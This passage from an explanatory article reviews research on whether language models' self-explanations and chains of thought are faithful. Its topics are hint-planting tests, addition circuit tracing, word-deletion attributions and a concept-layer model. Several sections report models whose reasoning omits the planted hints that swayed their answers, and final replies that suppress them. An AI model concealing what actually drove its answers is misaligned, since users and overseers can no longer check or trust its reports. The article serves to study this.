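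| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanations did better than substitutes written by other models in every family, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it came from explaining the answer sensibly, which another model could do as well. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the models that wrote the substitutes had not studied the first model's other answers.

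In one case where the explanation was misleading, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although a reader of its first explanation would have predicted that it would continue. Across all the models, the gain was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas of this kind, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

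Larger models explained their answers better, but only up to a point. The share of highly misleading explanations fell from 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one, but the stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a higher share (7.8%) than Gemini 3 Flash (5.8%).

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a steeper trend in two older families, LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5. They asked each model to classify a text, edit it as little as possible to change its own classification, and then classify the edited text. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Like the lender's counterfactuals, these edits are easy to check with one more query, but an edit that works may not be the smallest that would.

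When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence first, the edits more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. But the explanations were also less faithful, because the edits changed the models' classifications less often.

### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers can also plant a cue in a prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this design in 2023. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. On difficult reasoning tasks, these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

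Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models trained to write long chains of thought, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) instead describes 25% as a low point for some kinds of hint. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so greater detail was not a sign of completeness.

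The denominator of these percentages includes only answers that switched to the option the hint suggested, as *CRoS* (2026) explains for its own version of the test. If 100 questions contain a hint, 30 answers switch to the hinted option, and 12 of those 30 chains of thought mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 answers don't count, even if their chains of thought mention the hint.

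Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and another language model, acting as judge, classified 69.7% of the chains of thought as disclosing the hint's influence. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second procedure searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and its results for some hints differed widely from the single judge's.

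| What the hint claimed | Disclosure, single judge | Disclosure, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

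The keyword search counted any chain of thought that matched a phrase such as "professor believes". The single judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, so it would presumably reject a text that mentioned the professor but gave other reasons for the answer. The choice of procedure also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest disclosure rate of the 12 models by the second procedure but the seventh highest by the first.

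DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's study. The difference is weak evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria were broader, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime. Comparisons within Young's study are fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B. The newer model in each pair scored higher under both procedures, but two pairs are too few to show a general trend.

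Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less useful as models stop following the hints, because there will be fewer changed answers to examine. The models Young tested still followed 20% to 45% of hints, averaged across the kinds of hint.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

Some answers switch to the hinted option by chance, since a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes. Suppose ten answers switch to the hinted option, two of them by chance, and four chains of thought mention the hint. The measured disclosure rate is 40%, but the rate among the eight answers that the hint changed is 50%. *CRoS* reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match with the hinted answer is much less likely than with four options.

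Even if the hint changed the answer, a chain of thought that omits it may be incomplete without being false. For example, a professor's opinion might make a model work through option C first, and the chain of thought might then set out a calculation that actually led to C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. I think this is right about the word "faithful", but such a chain of thought doesn't tell users whether the answer would have been different without the professor's opinion.

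An explanation's failure to mention the hint also cannot show what happened inside the network. The hint may have raised the probability of C directly, with no intermediate step for the text to describe. Or the network may have represented something like "agree with the professor" without the text mentioning it. The disclosure rate is the same in both cases.

Young searched for keywords separately in the chains of thought and in the final replies. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained them, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models recognising the hint's influence and then suppressing it. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a reply that just names an option gives no reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the final reply will usually not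 learn about the hint.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared a self-explanation with the network's internals. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it gave only the answer, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these are enough to determine the sum, because if the estimate narrows it to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them, 95, ends in 5.

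When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this description from texts in which people explain addition, separately from learning to add.

The model describes the schoolbook method of addition, which is correct, but the network computed its answer differently. A test based on prediction would not expose the difference, because someone who believed the description would correctly predict that the model answers 94 to 36 + 58. Even the errors could look the same, since a person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 84, and so would a network whose estimate was ten too low.

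The tracing is also a post-hoc, model-specific explanation. The researchers worked with a more readable substitute for parts of the network, and this substitute may differ from the original. In the example, the model answered without a chain of thought. If a model writes out the carried 1 before the total, the total can depend on that written digit, and the schoolbook account may be at least partly true.

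### Deleting words to test an attribution

Feature attributions for text don't rely on the model's description of itself, and we can check them against its behaviour by deleting words. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the probability of the model's answer when we delete the words an explanation ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is the fall when we keep only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

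The model in the earlier "not good" example gave that review a 0.9 probability of being negative, "good" alone 0.1 and "not" alone 0.6. The two possible rankings score as follows:

| Word ranked first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| good | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) ran these tests on decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing a reply. The smallest, Tev1-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters), was tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another and how urgently a patient in an invented emergency note needs care. Delaunay compared LIME and KernelSHAP with *single-word deletion*, which scores each word by how much the probability falls when only that word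 is removed. The results are averages over deleting or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, sentence pairs | Sufficiency, sentence pairs | Comprehensiveness, emergency notes | Sufficiency, emergency notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word deletion | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.433 | 0.059 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.464 | −0.022 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.453 | −0.065 |
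| Random ranking | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.393 |

All three methods did far better than a random ranking, and the gap between LIME and KernelSHAP is too small to show which is better. The negative values mean the model was more confident when given only the top-ranked words than when given the whole note, which included irrelevant sentences. Single-word deletion did almost as well, and it needs 31 queries for a 30-word text, whereas Delaunay allowed KernelSHAP up to 512.

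Single-word deletion has the same flaw as ranking a lender's factors by changing each one alone: if either of two is enough, neither gets credit. Delaunay demonstrated this by planting rules. The instructions told a model to classify a routine note as urgent if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When either word is enough and both are present, Shapley values instead split the credit between them. This table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, for the cases in which the models followed the rule:

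| Planted rule | Single-word deletion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two | 100% | 98% | 100% |

These figures pool four models with up to 9 billion parameters, and each row covers fewer than 30 cases. They are still better evidence about faithfulness than the deletion scores alone, because the correct answer is known here. The deletion scores may favour LIME and KernelSHAP, since those methods also delete words.

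The order of the methods reversed when Delaunay compared their rankings with the sentences that contained the clinically important facts. On correctly classified notes, about 55% of the top words from single-word deletion came from those sentences, compared with 50% for LIME and 48% for KernelSHAP. This comparison measures plausibility, since a small model like Tev1-0.8B, which classified only 64% of the notes correctly, may rely on words outside those sentences.

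Deleting words also produces text unlike anything in the training data. Replacing them with a mask symbol did not help. KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on the sentence pairs fell from 0.658 to 0.584, which Delaunay attributes to the symbol's absence from the training data.

These methods are much harder to apply to a model that writes its answers, because a free-text answer has no single probability to track and every query takes longer. Delaunay estimates that 512 queries take 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast decision models but 4 to 41 minutes on a model that generates a structured reply or a chain of thought each time.

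### A language model built around named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose building the explanation into the model during training. They first extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that passes its results through a layer of these concepts just before choosing words. The score of each candidate word is an exact sum:

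score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything else

Steerling-8B shows users which concepts raised a word's score and lets them strengthen or suppress a concept to see how the output changes. It also traces its output to input words and training data. It was trained to fill in masked words, so inputs with masked words resemble its training inputs, which was not true of the decision models in Delaunay's tests.

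The developers report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. The gap may come from less training, the concept layer or both, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of making the model interpretable. The developers tested this more directly by training a series of smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. They conclude that the layer reduces performance slightly, that this reduction does not grow with scale, and that larger models predict the concepts more accurately and route more of their output through them.

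They describe this penalty as a fixed shift in the scaling exponents, the powers to which the amount of computing is raised to give the best model size and amount of training data. The effect of a fixed shift grows with the amount of computing. For example, changing an exponent by 0.01 changes the resulting quantity by about 2% for ten times as much computing and by about 7% for a thousand times as much. These changes are small, but the claim that the penalty stays constant for much larger models is an extrapolation.

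The concept layer accounts for only 4% of the model's parameters. Preparation is probably a larger burden, since a developer has to build the concept library and label the training text before training starts. Adding this kind of explanation to a finished model requires further training.

The sum is also exact only for the last step. Madsen and colleagues warned in 2024 that models described as inherently interpretable often constrain only part of the network and leave the rest a black box. In Steerling-8B, a concept labelled "medical emergency" might contribute a known amount to the word "urgent", but a large neural network determines how active that concept is. The label could also be slightly wrong if the concept responds to any mention of a hospital. A clinician could test this by changing the words in the note and checking when the concept becomes active.
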